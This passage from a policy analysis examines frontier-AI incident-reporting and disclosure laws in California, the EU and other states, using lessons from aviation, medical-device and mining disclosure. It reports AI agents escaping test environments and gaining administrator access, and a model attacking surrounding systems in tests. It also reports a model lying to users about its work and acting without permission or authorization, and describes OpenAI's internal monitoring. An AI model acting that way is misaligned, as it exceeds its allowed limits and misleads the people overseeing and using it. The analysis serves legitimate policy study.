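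On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson, however, said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would test the Act's disputed exemption for research.

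In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluating a model to fining its developer or removing the model from the market. The groups also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies tell it, for instance about their computing use. This second request seems more urgent, because the Commission is now assessing answers written by the companies under suspicion.

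The AI Office has also begun to share what it learns. In November, it briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts and interest groups, on recent incidents and AI capabilities.

### California's investigation becomes a lawsuit

California moved faster, suing OpenAI on November 16, about four months after the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the incident, and at the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He also said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

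The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's critical systems. The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Those older laws suit the case better in some ways, because under them the state doesn't have to show that an event was a critical safety incident and can ask a court to order OpenAI to change its practices.

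OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found, and that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

The two sides also disagree about the investigation. The California Department of Justice says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, even subpoenas got the state only part of the information it wanted in the seven weeks before it sued. A regulator without subpoena power, such as Cal OES, could expect to learn less from an unwilling company.

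The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The OpenAI case supports this prediction, since the investigation followed the company's public announcement rather than a mandatory report.

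### Three older reporting systems

**Aviation.** The TWA crash helped persuade the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. It now receives around 100,000 a year. Analysts can call the person who filed a report with questions before removing the name. When a report points to a current hazard, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

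Pilots also get something in return. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if all these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within 10 days.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports a year on deaths, injuries and malfunctions that may involve medical devices. Manufacturers must report even a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The state AI laws have no comparable rule.

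The reports are numerous but have serious gaps. In 1986, congressional auditors found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. At a rate of 1%, ten reports of a faulty pump would mean about 1,000 failures. If hospitals then reported twice the share of failures, the number of reports would double even if the pump was no worse. The FDA also let some manufacturers file summaries that it kept out of its public database. It ended that program in 2019 and released data on 5.7 million incidents, which doctors and researchers could have used years earlier.

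**Automated vehicles.** In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance systems. The original order gave them one day to report the most serious crashes and required an update ten days later. NHTSA publishes the data with the companies' names.

NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance, or 70%. But Tesla had far more cars with driver assistance on the road than most rivals, and its cars sent crash data back automatically, while other companies often had to wait for a customer to complain. NHTSA warned readers not to use the counts to compare manufacturers. The reports were more useful as leads for investigators, and an investigation that drew partly on them led Tesla to recall about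 two million cars in December 2023.

AI developers differ in the same way. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more escapes than one that barely looks, so a simple count would make it appear more dangerous. Regulators should therefore ask how a company found each incident and how much of its agents' activity it monitors.

### Candor against enforcement

Aviation mostly resolved the conflict between candor and punishment by having one agency, NASA, collect the reports and another enforce the rules. The AI laws separate these roles only partly. In Illinois, every incident report will go straight to the Attorney General, who can seek penalties. New York's office must consider passing its reports on. California's Cal OES can withhold a report from the Attorney General, so its role is the closest to NASA's. In the EU, the AI Office both receives the reports and investigates the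 companies.

OpenAI told the Attorney General about 80 incidents, and that figure now appears in the opening pages of a lawsuit against the company. Lawyers at other developers will remember this when a regulator asks them the same question. Still, the state alleges that OpenAI was already withholding most of the details, so a gentler approach might not have produced much more information.

Aviation's protections for people who report incidents would also need to change for AI. They protect individual pilots who admit honest mistakes, whereas an AI report comes from a company that may have saved money by skipping a safeguard. If reporting removed all penalties, a developer could skip safeguards and rely on filing a report to avoid punishment.

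A narrower bargain seems better, in which a state reduces the penalty for a breach only if the company promptly reports and fixes it, nobody was hurt, and the company hasn't made the same mistake before. The state would keep full penalties for failing to report and for false reports like the one Cruise filed about its robotaxi crash. Engineers could separately send confidential accounts to a body that has no power to punish their employer.

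### When only a few companies report

Removing the name from a report hides a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others, but it does little to hide one of five AI companies. Totals alone can also help identify who filed a report. If the state reports three incidents and one company filed two of them, that company knows a rival filed the third, and it can guess which rival if only one had problems that year.

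Cal OES could avoid this by publishing less, but other developers would learn nothing from a report that gave only a count of three. It could describe causes without the circumstances, for example that agents escaped because a test environment had an unintended internet connection. It could also ask the company for permission to publish more. Anonymity protects very little when the public already knows about an incident.

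Small numbers also make trends hard to see. If reportable incidents happen at random and average three a year, nearly one year in five will have five or more. A rise from three to five would therefore be weak evidence that AI had become more dangerous. The FDA can look for patterns across millions of reports, but Cal OES will have to study each case closely.

Having few companies also helps, because a regulator could call all of them in an afternoon to ask whether they use the same faulty testing tool. A hospital regulator with thousands of hospitals to contact could not have done this.

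Incidents may not be so scarce. In a separate suit against five AI companies, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that developers are investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. The plaintiffs are advocacy groups and haven't proved this in court, but OpenAI's own figure exceeds 80. The legal definition may be the main reason there are so few reports, and a state that collected near misses would have enough cases to look for patterns.

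## Whether mandated disclosure changes company behavior

From January, regulators in three states and the EU will be collecting reports from the same few companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for future policy, and it could do that even if no company changed its conduct. But many people support disclosure laws because they expect companies to behave better when others can see what they are doing. Researchers have tested this idea on restaurants, mines, hospitals and factories, with mixed results.

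### The action cycle

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who ran a research project on transparency policy at Harvard, developed an influential account of how disclosure works. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call it an "action cycle":

1. A law requires disclosure.
2. Companies publish new facts.
3. People who could use the facts notice and understand them.
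4. Those people act differently, for example by buying from someone else.
5. The company notices and works out why.
6. The company changes its conduct.

The cycle can break at any of the five links between these steps. If each link held 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole cycle would work about 17% of the time.

A policy can complete the cycle and change behavior without achieving its purpose. Nutrition labels meant to reduce heart disease, for example, fail if they lead shoppers to buy low-calorie cookies full of saturated fat. Fung and colleagues conclude that facts have to reach people when and where they already make decisions. A diner sees a hygiene grade while choosing a restaurant, but few patients compare hospitals' error rates on the way to an emergency room.

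Mandated disclosure can change a company's behavior even before outsiders read it. The American Prospect notes that anticipating bad publicity may be enough to make a company fix a problem. In June 1988, about a year before the US government first published factories' toxic releases, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. Companies had just been required to add up their releases for the government, so managers may have learned something from the totals as well as fearing bad publicity. Safety staff can also use an upcoming disclosure to win support for changes they have wanted for years.

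The AI laws can also change behavior by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A published commitment can therefore bind a company even if nobody reads it. Because this requirement regulates conduct, any change it produces shouldn't be credited to disclosure alone.

### Restaurants, water, mines and fracking

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post hygiene grades of A, B or C. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Fung and colleagues relied on this research when they classed the grades as highly effective, and the case became a standard argument for disclosure.

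Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) cast doubt on the health result when they reanalyzed it with more data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, and illness then fell as the outbreak ended. Other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, saw the same drop. The rise in inspection scores is also weaker evidence than it looks, because inspectors may have become more generous once a few points could decide whether a restaurant got an A. Grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but the 20% figure is not settled.

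A study of drinking water in Massachusetts provides better evidence. Since 1999, US water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Suppliers that serve at least 10,000 people must mail it, while smaller ones can use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) used this difference to study 517 suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They found that the mailing requirement reduced violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

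Large suppliers differ from small ones in other ways, which could explain part of the gap. Suppliers can also reduce violations without cleaning the water. Under the rules at the time, a large supplier broke the limit on coliform bacteria if more than 5% of its samples in a month tested positive. A supplier with 3 positives in 40 samples (7.5%) was over the limit, but 20 more clean samples would bring it down to 5%, which was allowed. Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe (2009) found evidence that some Massachusetts suppliers took extra samples to avoid violations.

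The study of mines is the most relevant to publicly traded AI developers. In 2010, Congress required mine owners to include their safety records in their securities filings. Those records were already available on a government website, so the law changed only where the information appeared. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines whose owners filed with the SEC with mines whose owners didn't. After the change, safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at mines whose owners filed, relative to the other mines. Output per hour of work fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the owners gave up some output to improve safety and didn't just make their records look better.

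The timing weakens this evidence. An explosion that killed 29 miners in West Virginia that April put pressure on large listed companies at about the same time as the new rule. The researchers tested whether the explosion explained the result and still found an effect, but no test can remove the doubt entirely.

Fracking is a useful case because the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Drillers inject fluid underground to release oil and gas, and many states began requiring them to disclose their wells and the chemicals they used. Because states did this at different times, Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon (2023) could compare changes in rivers after each rule with changes in rivers elsewhere. They found lower concentrations of four salts typical of fracking pollution. Drillers also used fewer toxic chemicals and had fewer spills, and the improvement was linked to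 pressure from local groups and the press. States often tightened other drilling rules in the same period, so the effect of disclosure is harder to isolate. Drillers could also withhold chemicals as trade secrets, much as AI developers can redact their reports. But the salt concentrations came from water measurements, so drillers couldn't have lowered them by changing what they reported.

### When the numbers improve and the conduct doesn't

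Monsanto promised to cut toxic releases that it reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database that covers thousands of factories. Reported releases across the inventory fell by nearly half in roughly its first decade, and supporters often cite this as proof that disclosure works. But factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and a new estimating method can lower the reported figure without lowering actual releases. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors didn't always show the large drops that factories reported.

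Reporting thresholds cause a related problem. A factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount, so one that drops just below that amount disappears from the data while still polluting. Bennear (2008) estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Under the state laws, an AI developer whose next model stays just under 10^26 operations would likewise stop publishing transparency reports on new models, whether or not the model was safer.

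Fung and colleagues still judge that the inventory reduced pollution overall. But they point out that journalists ranked the "worst polluters" by weight, which encouraged factories to cut the total weight of their pollution, not necessarily the most poisonous chemicals.

In 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how sick the patients were. State researchers reported that the adjusted rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Part of the fall occurred because hospitals began recording more risk factors, which made their patients look sicker and lowered their adjusted death rates.

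Surgeons could also improve their numbers by avoiding the patients most likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which published report cards, with patients in other states. It found that surgery shifted toward healthier patients, and that spending rose while outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. In a survey of Pennsylvania surgeons, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. The comparison covers only a few years, and report cards may have helped later as risk adjustment improved.

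AI developers can do something similar, because they choose which tests to run. A company that expects a bad result from a hard test of biological skills can run an easier one, and its report will look better even though the model hasn't changed. A law that makes failed tests public but doesn't specify the tests gives companies a reason to choose easier ones.

A company can also ignore a disclosure law. Since 2017, federal rules have required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of completing the main measurements. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them and for 64% overall, and compliance wasn't improving. The government could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day but hadn't fined anyone. SB 53's maximum penalty is larger, but California hasn't announced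 a penalty under that law either.

### The case against mandated disclosure

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues that mandated disclosure usually fails. It works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them properly, and ordinary people read, understand and use them. Most people don't, because the documents are too long and too numerous. Lawmakers keep passing such rules anyway because disclosure seems cheap and offends few people, and they may then feel they have dealt with the problem.

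Fung, Graham and Weil are less pessimistic than Ben-Shahar and Schneider, but not enthusiastic. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), they studied 18 disclosure policies and found such policies "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". A later brief from the Transparency Policy Project rates 15 American systems as highly effective, moderately effective or ineffective. The disagreement is partly about which laws to count, because Ben-Shahar and Schneider concentrate on disclosures such as loan terms and medical consent forms, which individuals have to understand on their own.

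Richard Craswell (2013) replied that disclosure can improve products even if it doesn't help most people choose among them. Suppose only one diner in 20 pays attention to hygiene grades. A restaurant with a 4% profit margin can't easily afford to lose 5% of its customers, so it may clean the kitchen for everyone. Ryan Bubb (2015) also defended disclosure, arguing that the evidence shows some designs work and others fail, which is a reason to study design rather than give up on disclosure.

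Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique applies less to the AI laws than to mortgage forms, because nobody expects a typical ChatGPT user to read a 200-page system card. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex needed only a few careful readers. But the complaint hasn't led to an announced case, so finding readers solved only part of the problem. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's political argument seems more relevant to the AI laws, because a legislature that has passed a transparency law may be slower to pass a stronger one.

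### How well frontier AI meets the conditions

The successful policies mostly used simple measures that people could compare. Anyone can understand a B grade in a restaurant window, and investors can compare safety citations at two mines. AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so readers can't tell whether "low risk" means the same thing at two companies. Mines also have injuries to count every year, but an AI catastrophe that kills 50 people may never happen, and its absence is weak evidence that a company is being careful.

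The people who use the information must also be able to act on it. Businesses can switch between AI companies, but they mostly care about price and performance. Each buyer would also bear only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe. People who live near a leaking well can pressure a local driller more easily than the general public can pressure an AI company about a threat to everyone.

Regulators can use disclosures to put pressure on companies when customers have little power to do so. Since 1975, US banks have had to disclose data on their mortgage lending, which now include borrowers' race and income. Community groups used the data to campaign against discrimination, and bank regulators considered them when deciding whether to approve mergers. Fung and colleagues credit this combined pressure with improving minorities' access to mortgages. Banks also found profitable customers they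 had overlooked. A state AI agency has no similar approval that it can withhold, so a developer that publishes a poor risk assessment may face little more than criticism. The European Commission can restrict a model, which gives its reviewers more leverage.

Other developers may be able to act on a disclosure faster than any other readers. OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search its own test logs. But that announcement was voluntary and public, and a confidential report to Cal OES wouldn't have prompted the search.

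Verification of AI developers' reports is weak so far. County inspectors assigned the restaurant grades and federal inspectors issued the mine citations, but AI developers mostly assess themselves. Their reports are therefore more like the Toxics Release Inventory, which also relies on self-reporting. Illinois's audits should help starting in 2028.

Of the conditions that make disclosure effective, frontier AI best meets repetition. Brookings, a think tank, describes SB 53's yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop. Companies also release new models every few months and must report on each one. These reports are less useful if a company replaces its tests each time, because readers can't compare the results. The public also sees only part of the information, since the summaries are confidential and Cal OES must anonymize its yearly report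 on incidents.

Whether disclosure changes behavior could depend heavily on whether people can tell who is responsible. Harvard's Ash Center describes research in which German police used excessive force less often after officers had to wear identification numbers. The center also reports that manufacturers removed harmful additives after phone apps let shoppers scan products and publicly criticize their makers.

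Frontier AI meets one condition fairly well and the others badly. Based on evidence from other industries, it is reasonable to expect modest improvements in whatever the law requires companies to write down, some gaming of the rules, and much less effect on anything expensive.

### What companies did to their frameworks

In practice, companies have published more documents since SB 53 took effect but have often promised less in them. KQED reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines, according to the Future of Life Institute's latest index. Several revisions show different causes at work:

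| 2026 | Developer | Change | Direction | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Made its promise to delay depend on having a significant lead | Weaker | Competition |
| February | Microsoft | Promised to discuss improvements every 12 months instead of every 6 | Weaker | Yearly review in the law |
| May | OpenAI | Published a separate framework for legal requirements | Clearer | Law |
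| By June | xAI | Dropped its numerical limit on lying | Weaker | Unclear |
| August | OpenAI | Expanded isolation and monitoring during training | Stronger | Hugging Face break-in |

Anthropic's earlier policy promised to hold a model back until the required safeguards were ready. Competition best explains why Anthropic weakened that promise. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure without much evidence, but the new clause itself refers to whether competitors will soon have a similar model. By July the policy also provided for outside review of risk reports, which strengthened Anthropic's commitment to transparency.

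This trend began before SB 53. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Liability for broken promises may have contributed to the weakening that followed, but the law doesn't explain all of it, because companies already had a reason to want flexibility.

Microsoft's change is better evidence that the law affects company behavior, though in an unwelcome direction. Microsoft cited regulatory obligations in its changelog, so the legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary practice. SB 53 allows companies to review their frameworks more than once a year, but a company that stops doing so can now point to the law as a respectable justification.

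OpenAI avoided this problem, at least formally, by writing a second document. When it announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework would continue to cover practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the older document may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on a legal compute threshold. Separate documents let a company experiment without rewriting its legal commitments each time, but they could also make it easier to argue that the more ambitious promises aren't legally binding.

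### Whether reports became more complete

The clearest improvement to expect from SB 53 is more punctual disclosure, because the law sets an exact deadline. In 2025, before the law applied, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available, and xAI took six weeks with Grok 4. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published system cards on the day they released their new models.

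That comparison overstates the law's effect, since OpenAI and Anthropic usually published on time before it existed. A fair test would follow the companies that used to publish late. The Midas Project's account of Google's Deep Think update suggests that Google, one of those companies, may have been late again in February 2026.

It is harder to tell whether the contents have improved, because no new edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index has come out since the law took effect. Anthropic's system cards are long, but they were already long in 2025. If lawmakers mostly required what the leading companies were already doing, as CSIS found, those companies are unlikely to change much. The law could have more effect on companies that lag behind, or on the leading companies in a few years if it keeps them from scaling back these practices.

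### OpenAI's summer of delays

OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI then expanded its safety tests, stopped internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 but restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to selected users.

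The changes included technical monitoring as well as paperwork. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. For work that uses $100 million of computing, the monitoring would cost $20 million, which is 20 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. A company is unlikely to spend this much mainly to avoid the fine.

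OpenAI also turned the incident into a test, giving models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, tried this in 56% of the tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra's result warrants some caution because OpenAI chose this test of its own product, but incident reporting is meant to encourage this kind of learning.

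OpenAI attributed the delays to the break-in and to the critical threshold in its own Preparedness Framework. It didn't mention a legal duty in either announcement. SB 53 may still have influenced the company, because once OpenAI had decided that Astra might be critical, releasing it without the safeguards promised in the framework could have violated that law.

The law can't explain why OpenAI slowed down and its main rival, Anthropic, didn't, because both companies were subject to SB 53 and the EU rules. Anthropic insisted in the same month that its safeguards were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were also preparing to sell shares, but they differed in what had just gone wrong and in what their newest models could do.

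Political pressure is another possible explanation for the slowdown. TechSpot notes that OpenAI announced it just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that wouldn't slow down. The threat may have affected the announcement, but it can't have caused OpenAI's decisions to pause some training and delay Astra, which came before it.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

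On September 28, OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. If disclosure laws caused the decision, they would have achieved far more than most of the policies above.

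Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The company's researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing.

SB 53 didn't forbid OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1. A model that lies about whether it finished a task doesn't necessarily create a catastrophic risk, and California lets companies release risky models as long as they follow their own frameworks and describe their assessments honestly. OpenAI could probably have published a legally adequate transparency report without saying much about either problem.

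The EU rules are a somewhat better candidate. Under the Code of Practice, OpenAI must judge a model's systemic risks acceptable before going ahead, and the Commission had been able to impose fines since August. But Jain didn't present the decision as a legal one. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes her as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and the bar she described was OpenAI's own.

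The prospect of disclosure may have influenced OpenAI. The company normally publishes alignment results in its system cards, so customers and reporters would have seen that the new model was more deceptive than the old one. Hiding the results would have been risky while California's Attorney General was investigating the company. However, OpenAI published such results before SB 53 existed, and the investigation led to claims under older laws.

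Recent incidents fit the timing better. Beaumont reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. GPT-6.1 had much the same problem, because it tended to act without permission. Releasing it to hundreds of millions of people a few days later would have been hard to defend even without a transparency law.

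The announcement also came the day before OpenAI's yearly developer conference opened and AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Announcing the decision then could show restraint to both audiences, which is a good reason to doubt that the publicity was accidental. The chance to show restraint is a less convincing reason for dropping the model, since OpenAI could have stayed silent and released it later.

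OpenAI had commercial reasons both to release GPT-6.1 Astra and to cancel it. Competition with Anthropic and Google should have encouraged a release. But an agent that takes unwanted actions and lies about them is a bad product, and OpenAI could wait without losing much. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had released GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models that same month. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so skipping GPT-6.1 left only a short gap.

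The most useful comparison is between two decisions OpenAI made while SB 53 was in force. In February, it released GPT-5.3-Codex after interpreting its framework in the way that required fewer safeguards. In September, it held back a model without citing any written threshold the model had crossed. Something other than the law must have changed, and the escapes of AI agents over the summer are the obvious candidate. The models also differed, so this isn't proof. Still, the escapes were probably the main reason OpenAI held back the second model, with commercial and political considerations making the decision easier and disclosure law contributing a little at most.

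### Separating the law from everything else

Other changes at OpenAI have similarly mixed causes. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. No state law requires this. In November, the company began letting four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, conduct "embedded" assessments of its models and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Illinois's audit requirement may have made outside assessment seem inevitable, but the assessments also followed months of public criticism and began the day California sued the company.

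Companies also respond to laws that don't exist yet. In September, OpenAI promised to build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support". Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company does this because it believes in the standards, hopes to shape future rules, or wants to make those rules seem unnecessary.

Researchers will struggle to do better than this kind of argument. Bennear and Olmstead studied 517 water suppliers and could compare those that had to mail reports with those that didn't. Only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, and the laws cover nearly all of them at once. New York and Illinois won't provide a comparison group in January because the same companies already comply in California. Comparing the companies before and after SB 53 is also difficult because they knew about the law months before it took effect, and the EU rules, the share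 offerings and the break-ins all came within about a year.

A study could instead compare each company's disclosures on subjects SB 53 covers, such as catastrophic risk, with those on subjects it leaves out, such as training data and child safety. If disclosures improved more on the covered subjects, the law would be a likely reason. Researchers could also track developers whose revenue passes $500 million, since their duties increase the following January 1 while other developers' duties stay the same. With only one or two such companies a year, the results would be suggestive at best.

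## Whether to require more than disclosure

If disclosure changes companies' conduct only modestly, lawmakers could instead require safer conduct directly. Before passing SB 53, California's Legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have done this, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Two years later, his administration is recommending many of the powers in the vetoed bill.

### How California came to start with disclosure

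AI companies made safety promises before any state required them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. No regulator could enforce either promise.

The federal government had already required some reporting under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

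State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 went well beyond reporting. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Mission Local reports that eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom against the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Newsom objected in particular that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. SB 53 also covers only the largest models.

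After the veto, Newsom asked the academic leaders Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to head a group of experts. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. Three weeks later, Wiener used its recommendations to expand SB 53, which until then had covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

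SB 53 turned only part of the companies' voluntary commitments into law. It made publication compulsory but left out the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, nevertheless describes the new duties as codifying the commitments.

### The evidence dilemma

The main argument for starting with disclosure is the "evidence dilemma", a term that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. The California report recommends policies that produce evidence, such as publication requirements, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

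People with different politics accept this argument. *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November, calls SB 53 "a critical first step".

A simple calculation shows when they would be right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that frontier AI is seriously dangerous. If it is, each year without strict rules brings a 5% chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Strict rules would prevent the disaster but cost $5 billion a year. Disclosure rules would cost $50 million a year and reveal after one year whether the danger is real.

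| Policy over ten years | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No rules | $50 billion |
| Strict rules from the start | $50 billion |
| Disclosure, then strict rules if the danger is real | $10 billion |

The $10 billion consists of $5 billion in expected harm during the first year, $4.5 billion for the 10% chance of needing nine years of strict rules, and $0.5 billion for disclosure. But starting with disclosure has no advantage if the disclosures reveal nothing, because the danger then continues for all ten years. The advantage also disappears if the disaster is likely to happen early. If a dangerous technology had a 50% chance of causing it in the first year, starting with disclosure would cost $55 billion, more than strict rules from the start.

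SB 53 was much easier to support than SB 1047 because it would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overstated. Legislators who doubted the risks could vote for a law that required a few rich companies to publish documents many of them already published. The Assembly's privacy committee passed the bill 10–0. The Carnegie Endowment observed in July 2025 that several states' bills had shifted from liability toward transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. National politics may have helped too, since the US Senate had just voted 99–1 to drop a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

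Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI didn't support the bill until after he had signed it. In August 2025, OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety" (OpenAI, 2025). In its letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI asked California to count compliance with those frameworks as compliance with state law.

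The expert report points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause great harm. Opponents of stricter rules could still easily misread the report as saying that governments should wait for a disaster. It also describes how tobacco and oil companies misrepresented what they knew about the harm from their products, which is a reason to have outsiders check companies' claims as well as to make companies publish them.

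### Why disclosure may not be enough

The most basic objection is that a published risk assessment doesn't stop a model from doing anything. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised Newsom this autumn, said that a frontier developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair, since SB 53 does regulate models, but Cal OES can't stop a training run the way a health inspector can close a cafeteria.

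Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, similarly told Mission Local that national security depends on planning a response before an attack comes. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and additional measures against loss of control.

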